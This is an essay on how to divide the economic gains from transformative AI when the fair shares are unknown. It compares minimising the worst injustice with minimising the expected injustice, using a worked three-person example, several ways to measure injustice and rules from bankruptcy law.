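# Minimising the Worst Injustice or the Expected Injustice When Sharing the Gains from Transformative AI

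## What is to be shared, and why the fair shares are unknown

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. If it arrives and humans keep control of it, it could make the world far richer. Somebody would then have to decide who gets what, whether by law, by contract or by letting existing owners keep what they receive. Philosophers have argued for centuries about what makes a division fair, without agreeing. So whoever divides the gains must do so without knowing each person's due share, which is what others owe that person if a given view of fairness is correct.

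Someone choosing a division under this uncertainty can use either of two rules. The worst-injustice rule is to pick the division that minimises the largest amount by which anyone might fall short of their due share. The expected-injustice rule is to give each view of fairness a probability and pick the division with the lowest average injustice, weighted by those probabilities. The two rules can lead to quite different divisions of the same gains.

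### What there is to share

The gains come in at least four forms. Firms that build or run AI systems earn profits. Buyers pay less for things that machines now make cheaply. People who own capital, such as company shares, computer chips or robots, hold a claim on future income, and that claim may rise in value. People also gain from access itself, when a system gives them medical advice or teaching they could not otherwise get. One form of gain can be widely shared while another stays concentrated. For example, a company can let everyone on Earth use its chatbot for free while a few hundred shareholders own the company.

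Institutions partly determine which form dominates. In *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, Nayebi (2026) argues that the same technical progress can end up as public benefit, private rent, lower prices, better-equipped workers or profit moved abroad, depending on taxes, public ownership and market concentration. Nayebi calculates how capable AI must become before a government could afford broad payments worth 11% of national output, but deliberately does not address who ought to receive the money.

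Income from work is spread fairly widely because everybody has one brain, but a single person can own any amount of capital. This is why people worry that a few will take most of the gains. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) builds this difference into a model of the economy. Output in the model requires physical capital, which includes chips and robots, and thinking, which humans or AI can supply. As long as some essential thinking requires humans, human work is the bottleneck. Wages for those tasks rise, AI's share of income peaks and then shrinks, and inequality drifts back towards its earlier level. Once AI can do every essential task, chips and robots become the bottleneck. Labour's share of income then tends to zero and physical capital's share tends to one, so what people earn depends almost entirely on what they own.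 In the long run even AI software earns almost nothing, because hardware is scarcer.

That result depends on full automation. In Growiec and colleagues' model, if AI transformed the economy but left a few indispensable tasks to humans, workers would keep a large part of the gains.

Ownership of capital is already concentrated. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a 2025 essay by Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, gives American Gini coefficients, which are 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. The coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. In 2022, 42% of Americans held no shares at all. Poorer households keep much of their wealth in their homes, which aren't used to make chips or robots. Many fast-growing firms also stay private, so ordinary savers can't invest in them. Private firms held 8% of American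 corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. Trammell and Patel expect similar inequality between countries. Poor countries have caught up by importing machines that make underused workers more productive, and that stops working when the machines no longer need workers.

The Japan Times' *Who gains in an AI-supercharged economy?* (2026) instead forecasts that the biggest rewards will shift from the builders of AI to its users. If that is right, profits would matter less and access would matter more, but people would still differ greatly in how much use they could make of AI.

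Nearly seven in ten Americans would require AI firms to give half their stock to a public fund, according to a June 2026 poll reported by Diamant (2026) in *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry’s economic benefits grows*. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) describes a fund that would start with 5% of the AI developer's shares, if stockholders approve. Choosing between 5% and 50% requires some view of why people outside these companies have a claim at all.

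### Grounds for a claim

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* lists rival principles including strict equality, priority for the worst-off, compensation for bad luck, welfare, desert and libertarian rights. The dispute over AI is mostly about contribution, property, need, equal standing and common inheritance.

Some people hold that those who make something valuable deserve a return in proportion to their contribution. The engineers who build an AI system contribute, and so do the people whose writing trained it. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated what it would cost to pay people to write the training text of 64 language models from scratch. They assumed that a writer produces 30 words a minute, with no time for thought, and earns $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. Even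 at that rate, the text would generally cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models did. Some publishers and social media platforms have licensing deals, but most of the writers got nothing. The estimate is good evidence that the writers' labour was enormous, but it is a poor guide to what fraction of the gains they deserve, because the cost of replacing a text differs from what the text adds to a model, and Kandpal and Raffel count every word alike, whatever its quality.

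Property is a separate ground from contribution, though people often confuse the two. Its best-known modern defender is the American philosopher Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Grant Babcock of Libertarianism.org explains that Nozick moved the argument from desert to entitlement. On this view, people are entitled to what they acquired justly or received through a just transfer, such as a gift or a sale. A woman who inherits shares in an AI company is therefore entitled to the dividends even if she has contributed nothing to it. An engineer who agreed to a fixed salary has no further claim, however brilliant the work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, the state Nozick defends protects life, liberty, property and contract, and does not use its power to redistribute income. Investors can appeal to this ground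 directly, since they put up the money and hold legal title to what it built.

A claim from need holds whatever part the claimant played in making the technology. A family without clean water, for example, has a claim because it lacks water and others could supply it.

People have a claim to equal standing as members of a society, whether they are rich or poor. Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, develops this claim from the work of John Rawls, the American philosopher who asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it. Gabriel argues that unregulated markets would probably leave some people so badly off that they had to accept whatever terms the rich and powerful offered, and would therefore no longer be equal citizens. AI systems already help to decide who gets a loan, insurance or welfare,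 so the principles that protect equal standing apply to them too. These principles do not yet require equal shares, because Rawls's difference principle permits inequalities of income and wealth that work to the greatest benefit of the worst-off. A stricter egalitarian would say that people of equal standing should get the same.

That leaves common inheritance. Nobody alive today invented logic or algebra, and nobody made the minerals in a chip. Thomas Paine argued in 1797 that the earth in its uncultivated state belongs to everyone in common. If that is true of land and minerals, or something like it is true of accumulated knowledge, then those who use the inheritance to build AI owe the other heirs a return.

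### The case that everyone has a claim

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) give the fullest recent statement in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*. They defend the "Central Claim" that everyone in the world has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who had no direct part in creating it. An opportunity to benefit would not satisfy this claim. They give five arguments for it and acknowledge the weaknesses of each.

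Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's case from human rights begins with basic needs such as food, health and schooling. If a technology is necessary for meeting those needs, or is the best feasible way to meet them, people whose needs are unmet have a claim to it. The duty to help can pass to technology companies when governments fail. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh admit that this claim ends once everyone's rights are secure.

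Beneficence, the duty to do good, has no such ceiling. This holds even if morality does not always demand the best possible outcome, as long as people ought to do something extraordinarily good when it requires little sacrifice. Critics will point out that building advanced AI costs a great deal. The reply that this cost is small compared with the benefit works only if we should judge a sacrifice against what others gain from it, and some moral philosophers think that the absolute size of the sacrifice matters as well.

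Another argument is based on luck. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before age five than a child born in a high-income country, and no child chooses where to be born. If it is unfair for people to be worse off through no fault of their own, those who control a powerful technology have a reason to use it to even out life chances. An opponent can agree that this is unfair but still deny that people have a duty to repair what they did not cause.

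Gabriel and Kasirzadeh then appeal to what they call the global tree of knowledge, which combines a version of common inheritance with a version of contribution. Scientists and engineers draw on ideas that earlier generations developed and left open to all, within a practice whose members expect those who use these ideas to contribute in return. Today's AI industry also depends on living people across the world, including miners, teachers and the taxpayers who fund universities and power grids. On this view, everyone who contributes, even indirectly, should get something in return. Small children and fishers on a remote island may not have contributed in any traceable way. But since nobody can measure contributions finely, the best way to avoid giving contributors less than they are due is to spread the benefits to everyone.

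The fifth argument concerns the world economy. Trade rules, treaties and sanctions bind people who never agreed to them and shape their whole lives, so principles of justice apply to this system. It fails even undemanding principles, because about 650 million people are hungry. Those who profit from an unjust system, including AI developers, share the duty to fix it.

Nozick would object on two points. He argued that passively benefiting from a public good does not oblige people to pay for it, or at least does not give others the right to force them to. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that AI developers are hardly passive, since they gather public knowledge on an industrial scale and make money from the result. Fairness may also require a payment that nobody has the right to enforce. The second objection concerns exclusive ownership. A libertarian may hold that building a thing gives the builder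 the right to exclude everyone else from it. But this would let one person's act impose a duty on billions of others who never agreed to it, which Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think is hard to justify, especially when many parties helped make the thing.

A follower of Nozick can still answer that chip makers, miners and staff are owed nothing more, because they voluntarily agreed to the price they were paid. This answer is weakest for the writers whom Kandpal and Raffel describe, most of whom neither agreed to a price nor received one. If writers own the use of their text, AI companies owe them something even on a strict view of property.

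If the Central Claim is right, it rules out a world in which the owners of AI keep everything, but it does not fix anyone's share. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh say that people may still disagree about how much each person should get and whether the shares should be even. They also allow that everyone may have a significant claim while some, such as major contributors, have a larger one. Their arguments support different divisions. The argument from human rights favours people below a threshold, and only until they reach it. The argument from beneficence favours whoever would benefit most from the next unit. The argument from luck favours those with the worst start in life, while the argument from contribution favours those who contributed most, many of whom are already rich. The arguments do converge on the view that everyone should get something, but a person who has to divide the gains needs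 to know how much each should get.

### Ignorance of facts and ignorance of morals

Some of what the divider does not know is factual. Kandpal and Raffel note that most web pages carry no machine-readable record of who wrote them, and most AI companies disclose only how much text they used. Even when a text is known, the cost of writing it is hard to estimate. By Kandpal and Raffel's method, writing the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560, but its fifteenth edition cost $32 million before printing. Better records and methods would narrow such gaps.

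No record would remove moral ignorance. Even if a perfect ledger listed every hour anyone ever spent on anything that went into an AI system, two people could accept every entry and still disagree about how to divide the gains, because one thinks shares should follow hours worked and the other thinks only need counts. The first could calculate the fair shares from the ledger, but the second would have to find out what people need, such as who is hungry.

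The two kinds of ignorance are not always easy to separate. Suppose that an AI system would be worthless without its engineers' code, and also worthless without its writers' text. If a contribution is measured by the value that would be lost without it, the code and the text each account for 100% of the value, which adds up to 200%. More data cannot settle how to divide the value, because someone has to decide whether to measure contribution by hours, by cost or in some other way, and that decision is partly moral. Moral views also determine which facts are worth finding out, since nobody needs to know who wrote what if equal shares are fair.

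### Ada, Ben and Chloe

In a small example, three people are to share 100 units of gains from an AI system. Ada built the system, and Ben's work trained it. Chloe is poor and contributed only indirectly, as taxpayers and miners do. Each of three views of fairness yields a candidate distribution, which is a complete list of due shares that might be the fair one.

| View of fairness | Ada | Ben | Chloe |
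|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | 70 | 20 | 10 |
| Need | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| Equality | 33⅓ | 33⅓ | 33⅓ |

The numbers are stipulated, and the list could be longer. Someone unsure how much of the system's value came from Ben's work might add a second contribution row, such as 50/40/10. A follower of Nozick who thinks Ada has clean title to the system might add a row that gives her all 100. Each row therefore combines a moral view with the facts that view makes relevant. The example keeps the total at 100 however the three divide it, although a real division could change how much there is to share.

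No division of the 100 units is sure to give all three people at least their due shares. Guaranteeing that, whichever row is correct, would take 70 units for Ada, 33⅓ for Ben and 60 for Chloe, or 163⅓ in all. The divider could adopt a single row, but if they pick 70/20/10 and need turns out to be the right standard, Chloe gets 10 units when she was due 60. A compromise such as 40/25/35 avoids this 50-unit error, but it matches none of the rows, so if any of the three is correct, somebody is certain to get too little. The divider has to decide whether a certain but smaller injustice is better than the risk of a large one, and whether the answer should depend on how probable each row is.

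## What counts as an injustice, and how its size is measured

The 40/25/35 compromise leaves Ada 30 units below her due share if the contribution view is right, and Chloe 25 below hers if the need view is right. Ada's larger shortfall is the greater injustice only if a missing unit is equally bad whoever lacks it and whatever the reason it was due. Minimising the worst injustice and minimising the expected injustice both require a measure of injustice, and there are several to choose from.

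### Injustice as distance

Rabinowicz (2011), in *Presumption of Equality as a Requirement of Fairness*, measures the unfairness of a division by its distance from the fair one. Each possible division of the 100 units is a point in a space, and one of these points is the fair division, though the divider does not know which. Rabinowicz writes d(a, b) for the unfairness of division a if b is the fair one. A function like d is an injustice measure. Rabinowicz built it to find out when equal shares are the best choice for someone who cannot tell people apart, but it works for any set of candidate distributions.

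Rabinowicz gives five conditions that such a measure might meet:

- Non-negativity: d(a, b) ≥ 0. No division is better than perfectly fair.
- Minimality: d(a, b) = 0 if and only if a = b. Only the fair division is free of injustice.
- Symmetry: d(a, b) = d(b, a). Choosing a when b is fair is as bad as choosing b when a is fair.
- Triangle inequality: d(a, b) + d(b, c) ≥ d(a, c). A detour through a third division is never shorter than the direct route.
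- Impartiality: swapping the same people in both divisions leaves the distance unchanged.

A measure of injustice need not satisfy symmetry or the triangle inequality. Rabinowicz points out that expected unfairness makes sense without them, and both have moral consequences that people may reject. Under symmetry, giving equal shares to two people who deserve 80 and 20 is as unjust as giving 80 and 20 to two people who deserve equal shares. The philosopher Louis Katzner, whom Rabinowicz quotes, thought that the case for presuming equality depended on which of these two mistakes one prefers.

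The triangle inequality rules out the view that injustice grows faster than the shortfall. Suppose two people are due 50 each, one gets only 30, and injustice is the square of the shortfall. The injustice is then 400. But the steps from 50/50 to 40/60 and from 40/60 to 30/70 count for 100 each, so the triangle inequality allows at most 200. Anyone who thinks that being 20 short is four times as bad as being 10 short therefore has to reject the triangle inequality.

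Minimality needs an adjustment if several divisions would be equally fair. Someone might accept any division that gives everyone at least a floor of 20 units. Rabinowicz suggests measuring the distance to the nearest fair division in such cases. On this view, 70/20/10 is unjust only because Chloe is ten units below the floor.

Impartiality is much harder to give up. Without it, a divider could treat a ten-unit shortfall for Ada as worse than the same shortfall for Ben only because it is Ada's. Impartiality does not require equal shares, since Ada may still be due more because she built the system.

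### Shortfalls and surpluses

If the contribution view is right, 40/25/35 puts Ada 30 units below her due share, Ben 5 above and Chloe 25 above. The injustice is 30 if only shortfalls count, and 60 if every departure counts in either direction. The doubling is no accident. Let xᵢ be what person i gets and yᵢ what they are due. Both lists add up to 100, so the differences between them add up to zero, and the surpluses must equal the shortfalls in total. Therefore

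Σ max(0, yᵢ − xᵢ) = ½ Σ |xᵢ − yᵢ|.

For a fixed total, counting surpluses as well as shortfalls doubles the summed injustice of every division, so a divider who adds up the injustices will rank the divisions in the same order either way. Van Gils (2019), in *The Aggregation Problem for Scanlonian Contractualism*, finds the same doubling in lotteries. Suppose fairness entitles someone to a 10% chance of winning a prize, and the organiser gives that chance to a rival. The unfairness is 10 if only the loss matters, and 20 if the rival's surplus matters too.

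The equation fails when part of the gains is wasted. With 40/20/30, ten units are lost. Ada is 30 short and Chloe is 20 over, so half the sum of these differences is 25, which is less than the shortfall of 30.

Wintein and Heilmann (2024), in *How to be absolutely fair Part I*, give a reason to count only shortfalls. If a debtor owes a man 20 and pays him 30, the man's claim is 100% satisfied, not 150%, and the other ten is a gift. Someone who thinks undeserved wealth is unjust in itself will disagree. Suppose a 70/20/10 split was fair, and Ada's share then rises from 70 to 80 with ten extra units that nobody else could have used. This takes nothing from anyone, but the new split is unjust under a measure that includes surpluses. The worst-injustice rule counts only shortfalls.

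### Amounts, proportions and wellbeing

On the contribution view, 60/20/20 leaves Ada ten units short and 70/10/20 leaves Ben ten units short. The injustices are equal in absolute terms, but Ben's is larger in relative terms, because he has lost half of what he was due and Ada has lost a seventh.

Relative shortfall fits the thought that leaving someone with nothing is especially bad. Van Gils notes that cutting a person's chance from 1% to zero seems different from cutting it from 49% to 48%, although both are cuts of one percentage point. But this measure can also rank very small losses above large ones. A person who was due one unit and got none has lost 100%, while Ada, if she gets 20 of her 70, has lost only 71%. It would be odd to conclude that losing one unit is worse than losing fifty.

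Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses treatments for the health service, uses both absolute and proportional shortfall. *A Guide to Calculating Severity Shortfall for NICE Evaluations* (Wailoo, 2024) gives the example of patients aged 20 who could expect 60 more years in full health, but whose illness leaves them the equivalent of 25. Their absolute shortfall is 35 years and their proportional shortfall is 35/60, or 0.583. NICE multiplies a treatment's benefits by 1.7 if patients lose at least 18 years of full health or at least 95% of what they could expect, and it applies the higher weight when the two tests differ. An old patient who loses 1.9 of 2 remaining years qualifies under the proportional test, and a child who loses 18 of 25 qualifies under the absolute test. Using both tests avoids a choice between the measures, but it still requires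 a judgement that losing 18 years should count as much as losing 95%.

A relative measure also removes the symmetry between treating equals unequally and treating unequals equally. If two people are due 50 units each and get 80 and 20, one of them loses 30 units, or 60% of the share they were due. If they are due 80 and 20 and get 50 each, the person due 80 also loses 30 units, but that is only 37.5% of their due share. Anyone who measures injustice in proportions therefore answers Katzner's question by counting unequal treatment of equals as the worse mistake.

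Units of money are also a poor guide to what people lose. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2024) discusses a case in which ten people each need five units of food or medicine to survive, but there are only forty units. If everyone gets four units, all ten die, whereas if eight people get five each, only two die. The shortfalls add up to ten units either way, but the largest is one unit under equal shares and five under the unequal division. Minimising the largest shortfall in units therefore means choosing the division in which everyone dies. If losses are counted in lives instead, the largest loss to any one person is the same in both divisions, but the unequal division reduces the total from ten deaths to two.

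Temkin (*Inequality*, 2001) thinks that people who care about equality should care largely about equality of welfare, in a broad sense that includes freedom and what people are able to do, and should also give separate weight to equality of opportunity. He accepts that aiming at equal incomes or resources may be better in practice, because equal welfare can be very hard to pursue.

The choice between measuring injustice in money and in wellbeing also affects the dispute between moral views about sharing AI gains. Thirty units might pay for a child's schooling in Chloe's family and make no difference to how Ada lives. But if Ada earned them by her work, a believer in contribution will say that taking them wrongs her just as much as if she were poor. Measuring every injustice in wellbeing makes those done to productive rich people look smaller, and using money does the same to those done to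 the poor. The divider could use a different measure for each view, but would then have to convert between them.

### Adding up shortfalls or taking the largest

A division usually wrongs several people, so a measure also has to combine their shortfalls. Rabinowicz considers a family of formulas known as Minkowski distances:

d(a, b) = (Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|ᵏ)^(1/k), with k at least 1.

When k is 1, this is the sum of the differences, or city-block distance. When k is 2, it is Euclidean, or straight-line, distance. A higher k gives large differences more influence, and as k grows the result approaches the largest difference. The same formula works on shortfalls alone. If two people are each 12 units short, the result is 24 for k = 1, 17.0 for k = 2 and 12.9 for k = 10, and it keeps falling towards 12 as k rises.

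Suppose the need view is right, so Ada, Ben and Chloe are due 10, 30 and 60. A 34/18/48 division leaves Ben and Chloe each 12 short, while a 30/30/40 division leaves only Chloe short, by 20.

| Measure | 34/18/48 | 30/30/40 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of shortfalls | 24 | 20 |
| Euclidean, shortfalls only | 17.0 | 20 |
| Largest shortfall | 12 | 20 |
| Euclidean, all differences | 29.4 | 28.3 |
| Largest difference | 24 | 20 |

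30/30/40 ranks better by the sum, but 34/18/48 ranks better by the largest shortfall. The last two rows show that counting surpluses can change the ranking when k is above 1, although it makes no difference under a plain sum. Ada's 24 extra units in 34/18/48 then count as one large departure, which reverses the Euclidean ranking.

The largest shortfall is not a symmetric measure, because it can change when the chosen division and the fair one are swapped. If the divider chooses 34/18/48 when 10/30/60 is fair, the largest shortfall is 12. It rises to 24 if the divider chooses 10/30/60 when 34/18/48 is fair, because Ada gets 10 when she was due 34. Anyone who adopts the worst-injustice rule has therefore already given up symmetry.

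Temkin describes intuitions on both sides. If a bully humiliates people, it seems particularly unfair for a few to bear all of it while everyone else leads a normal life, which suggests looking at the size of each person's complaint. But when Temkin asks audiences which periods in history had the worst inequality, they often name medieval Europe, where a few nobles lived in luxury and almost everyone else was poor. That suggests the number of complaints matters too. Temkin's complaints come from comparing people with one another, but the same conflict arises when measuring how far people fall short of what they are due.

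The problem of how to combine individual shortfalls becomes acute when the claimants are the whole world. If only the largest shortfall matters, leaving one person ten dollars short is worse than leaving eight billion people nine dollars short each. If only the sum matters, leaving a million people one dollar short each is worse than leaving one person $900,000 short. Both conclusions are hard to believe. Euclidean distance (k = 2) avoids them. In the first case, it gives about 805,000 for the eight billion people and 10 for the one person. In the second, it gives 1,000 for the million people and 900,000 for the one person. But the idea of justice gives no reason to set k at exactly 2, and a different value would weigh the size of shortfalls against their number differently.

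*The size of inequality and its badness*, a response to Temkin's work, distinguishes how large a gap between two people is from how bad it is. The size can be the plain distance between their welfare levels, while the badness may give extra weight to larger gaps. On that approach, k expresses a judgement about how bad large shortfalls are.

None of these measures shows whether the same group keeps falling short. Hertweck and colleagues distinguish what the ideal distribution is from how departures from it are spread across groups. If people in poor countries were always the ones to fall short, many would call that a further injustice, even if no individual's shortfall were larger.

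Combining people's shortfalls is a separate step from combining views of fairness. The expected-injustice rule averages injustice over the views, but injustice under each view can be measured as the sum of the shortfalls, the largest shortfall or anything in between. So someone can object to adding up small losses across many people without objecting to the use of probabilities.

### The poorest person and the most wronged person

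If Ada gets 40 units, Ben 25 and Chloe 35, Ben has the least, but he is the most wronged only if equality is the right standard. If contribution is the right standard, Ben has five units more than he is due, and Ada is the most wronged, although she has the most. If need is the right standard, Chloe is 25 units short and Ben only 5. Moving five units from Ada to Ben would help the poorest person, but if contribution is the right standard, it would raise the largest injustice from 30 to 35.

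Minimising the worst injustice is therefore different from Rawls's difference principle, which aims to make the worst-off as well off as possible. Temkin makes a related point about desert when he says that a prisoner who could have lived as well as others but freely chose a life of crime is worse off than most people, but not unfairly so.

Economists who study unfair inequality often measure how far the actual distribution of income lies from an ideal one. In VoxEU's *Measuring unfair inequality*, for example, the ideal distribution gives groups with different circumstances the same average income. *Measuring unfair (in)equality* measures the unfairness of Norwegian incomes from 1986 to 2005, using views of justice that take personal responsibility into account. By its "unfairness Gini", incomes before tax became less fair over the period, although their ordinary Gini coefficient fell.

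### Claims and their strength

The philosopher John Broome's influential theory of fairness starts from claims instead of distances. A claim in Broome's sense is a duty that others owe to the person herself. It may come from need, a right, a debt of gratitude or several of these at once. In his theory, fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength.

Wintein and Heilmann illustrate this with Romeo, who owes Abram 20 and Benvolio 60 but has only 40 left. The two claims differ in amount but are equally strong, so fairness requires Romeo to satisfy the same fraction of each, for instance by paying Abram 10 and Benvolio 30. Claims can also be equal in amount and differ in strength. If Anna worked one day a week on a joint project and Beta worked three, both have a claim on the 20 units it earned. Beta's claim is three times as strong, so the fair division is 5 for Anna and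 15 for Beta.

On Broome's theory, Romeo would be just as fair if he paid 5 and 15 and kept the rest. Piller explains in *Treating Broome Fairly* that this is deliberate. Fairness for Broome is purely relative, so people with equal claims who all get nothing are treated equally and have no complaint of unfairness. Broome does think that claims ought to be satisfied, but he treats this as a moral requirement separate from fairness. If the contribution view is right, 35/10/5, with half the gains thrown away, is perfectly fair in Broome's sense, although the three people together get 50 units less than their claims.

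Rabinowicz judges such cases differently. In one example, two candidates deserve scholarships, one scholarship is better than the other, and nobody knows which candidate deserves the better one. Withholding both would treat the candidates equally, but Rabinowicz calls it grossly unfair, and worse than giving the better scholarship to the wrong person. Wintein and Heilmann also hold that fairness is partly absolute, meaning that it depends on whether each person gets what they are owed, whatever others get. Even if Romeo pays 10 and 30, the best he can do, Abram still gets ten less than Romeo owes him.

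A divider who must minimise shortfalls needs to know whether a due share is the whole claim or a fair part of what is available. Abram is ten units short of his claim but not short of his fair part of the 40. The candidate distributions for Ada, Ben and Chloe each add up to 100, so they list fair parts, and Chloe's 60 units on the need view may still leave some of her needs unmet. As long as the divider hands out all 100 units, Broome's proportions and the due shares identify the same division as fair, and the disagreement about waste does not arise.

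### Ten units of contribution and ten units of need

Suppose a division leaves Ada ten units short if contribution is the right standard, and Chloe ten units short if need is. The simplest policy is to count the two shortfalls as equally bad. Each standard already sets how much each person is due, and treating every missing unit alike seems to avoid taking sides.

Many people will feel that Chloe's loss is worse. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh note that when a technology is the only way to secure a human right, such as a medicine during an epidemic, people usually think the urgent need for it overrides anyone's right to control it exclusively. On many philosophical accounts, urgency depends on how severe the person's situation is. But someone who thinks contribution is the right standard can reply that, by that standard, Chloe's hunger is a misfortune and not an injustice, while withholding what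 Ada earned is an injustice however little she would miss it. So the appeal to urgency persuades only people who already think that need creates claims.

Broome's notion of strength does not settle the matter. Wintein and Heilmann define strength by comparing the reason for satisfying one person's claim with the reasons for satisfying other people's, so it applies only when both claims exist. If only contribution creates claims, Chloe's need gives her no claim to compare with Ada's. Someone who thought that both contribution and need create claims could compare their strength. But this mixed view would be a fourth row in the table of candidate distributions, and a person who believed one of the other three would have no reason to accept how it weighs need against contribution.

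Another option is to rescale the views so that the worst possible division is equally bad on each. On the contribution view, the worst division gives everything to Chloe, who is due 10, and the shortfalls add up to 90. On the need view, it gives everything to Ada, and the total is again 90. On the equality view, the total is at most 66⅔, so each missing unit would have to count as 1.35 to bring it up to 90. This treats the views alike in one respect, but an egalitarian may believe that less is at stake, and then the rescaling exaggerates the injustice.

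The choice of weights can change which division is best under each rule. For example, we can compare the compromise of 40/25/35 with an alternative of 30/25/45, which moves ten units from Ada to Chloe. We assume that the three views are equally probable and that the expected-injustice rule uses the sum of the shortfalls.

| | 40/25/35 | 30/25/45 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest shortfall, all units alike | 30 | 40 |
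| Largest shortfall, need counted double | 50 | 40 |
| Average total shortfall, all units alike | 22.8 | 23.9 |
| Average total shortfall, need counted double | 32.8 | 30.6 |

If all units count alike, both rules prefer 40/25/35. If shortfalls on the need view count double, both prefer 30/25/45. The worst-injustice rule needs slightly less information, because the divider only has to know which of two shortfalls is worse, not by how much. But a divider who cannot say whether Chloe's missing ten units are worse than, less bad than or as bad as Ada's cannot apply either rule to them.

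## Minimising the worst injustice to any individual

Suppose the divider counts every missing unit alike, whoever lacks it and whichever view of fairness makes it due. The worst-injustice rule then needs nothing beyond the table of due shares. Let T be the total to divide, xᵢ what person i gets, and yᵢᵏ what person i is due under candidate distribution k. The rule is to choose the shares that

minimise maxₖ maxᵢ max(0, yᵢᵏ − xᵢ), with every xᵢ at least zero and Σ xᵢ = T.

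The expression takes two maxima, apart from the max(0, …) that excludes surpluses. The maximum over the candidate distributions identifies the view under which the division does worst, and the maximum over people identifies who falls furthest short under that view.

### Solving it

The divider can take the maximum over views and the maximum over people in either order, so we start with views. A person's shortfall is largest under the view that gives that person the most. Let Mᵢ be the largest share due to person i under any view. Person i's largest shortfall is then Mᵢ − xᵢ, and the divider's task is to make the largest of these shortfalls as small as possible.

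Now suppose nobody may fall more than λ units short. Person i must get at least Mᵢ − λ, or nothing if that number is negative. These minimum payments shrink as λ grows, and the smallest λ that works is the one at which they exactly use up the gains:

Σ max(0, Mᵢ − λ) = T.

Nothing is left over at that point, so each person gets exactly the minimum, xᵢ = max(0, Mᵢ − λ), and any other division would make the worst injustice larger.

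Ada's highest due share is 70, Ben's is 33⅓ and Chloe's is 60. These add up to 163⅓, which is 63⅓ more than the 100 available. If each person loses a third of the excess, or 21.1, Ada gets 48.9, Ben gets 12.2 and Chloe gets 38.9.

| If this view is right | Ada (48.9) | Ben (12.2) | Chloe (38.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | 21.1 short | 7.8 short | 28.9 over |
| Need | 38.9 over | 17.8 short | 21.1 short |
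| Equality | 15.6 over | 21.1 short | 5.6 over |

With this split, nobody can end up more than 21.1 units short, whereas 40/25/35 could leave Ada 30 short. But only three of the nine due shares affect the answer. Even if Ada were due 10 units under ten more views, her share would still be 48.9.

Rabinowicz also considers minimising the worst case, but with only one of the two maxima. He picks the division whose greatest distance from any candidate distribution is smallest. If distance is the sum of the shortfalls, 40/25/35 is one of the best divisions in the example. Its total shortfall is 30 under the contribution view, 30 under the need view and 8.3 under equality. No division can keep all three totals below 30, because the contribution and need distributions are 60 apart. The worst-injustice rule's division has a total shortfall of 38.9 if the need view is right. Looking at individuals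 one at a time therefore changes the result a good deal and leaves Ben worse off.

### The same sum in bankruptcy law

*Axiomatic and game-theoretic analysis of bankruptcy and taxation problems* (Thomson, 2014) surveys rules for dividing a bankrupt's estate among creditors when the debts exceed its value, and traces the constrained equal losses rule to Maimonides in the twelfth century. This rule starts by awarding every creditor the full debt, then takes the same amount from each until the awards add up to the estate. A creditor whose award reaches zero drops out, and the others continue to lose equally. With debts of 70, 33⅓ and 60 and an estate of 100, the rule gives exactly the shares above.

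*Historical claims problems* describes three other classical rules, which divide the same estate differently.

| Rule | Ada | Ben | Chloe | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained equal losses: losses as equal as possible, nobody below zero | 48.9 | 12.2 | 38.9 | 21.1 |
| Talmud: a hybrid of equal losses and equal awards | 46.7 | 16.7 | 36.7 | 23.3 |
| Proportional: the same fraction of every debt | 42.9 | 20.4 | 36.7 | 27.1 |
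| Constrained equal awards: equal payments, nobody above their debt | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 36.7 |

If shortfalls are measured in relative terms, the worst-injustice rule becomes the proportional rule. The largest fraction by which person i can be short is 1 − xᵢ/Mᵢ, and the highest of these fractions is minimised when they are all equal, here at 38.8%.

Experimental subjects do not seem to favour equal losses. Thomson reports one experiment in which a large majority chose the proportional rule over the equal-awards and equal-losses rules, although the strength of the preference depended on how the experimenters framed the problem. In another, answers were closer to proportional when a firm had failed and closer to equal when a pension scheme could not pay what it had promised. These subjects were judging debts that everyone agreed were real.

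The comparison with bankruptcy also fails here, because a bankrupt person owes every creditor at once, while Ada's 70 and Chloe's 60 come from views that contradict each other. On any one view, 100 units are exactly enough. The shortage of 63⅓ appears only because the divider has picked each person's highest number from different rows. So a good argument for equal losses among creditors doesn't by itself support the worst-injustice rule. Thomson mentions a model that fits better, in which each uncertain claim is a range. Ada's runs from 10 to 70, Ben's from 20 to 33⅓ and Chloe's from 10 to 60. The worst-injustice rule uses only the top of each range.

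### The argument from complaints

The best case for the rule comes from the idea that a division must be justifiable to each person it affects. (This is not Rawls's argument for maximin, which starts from ignorance of one's own place in society.)

The case for minimising the worst injustice to any individual starts from the fact that injustice happens to separate people. If two people are each 12 units short of what they are due, nobody suffers an injustice of 24. Nagel observes in *The Justification of Equality* that the problem of distribution arises about individual human lives, each with a claim to consideration. Utilitarians add up everyone's interests, so one person's claim can be counted and still be entirely outweighed.

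On this view, other people's gains therefore do not cancel a person's complaint. Politika retells a well-known case from the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room during a World Cup match and is getting very painful electric shocks. Sparing him means interrupting the broadcast for about fifteen minutes while millions are watching. A utilitarian has to ask whether the viewers' small annoyances add up to more than Jones's pain. Scanlon thinks we should help Jones, because no single viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as his.

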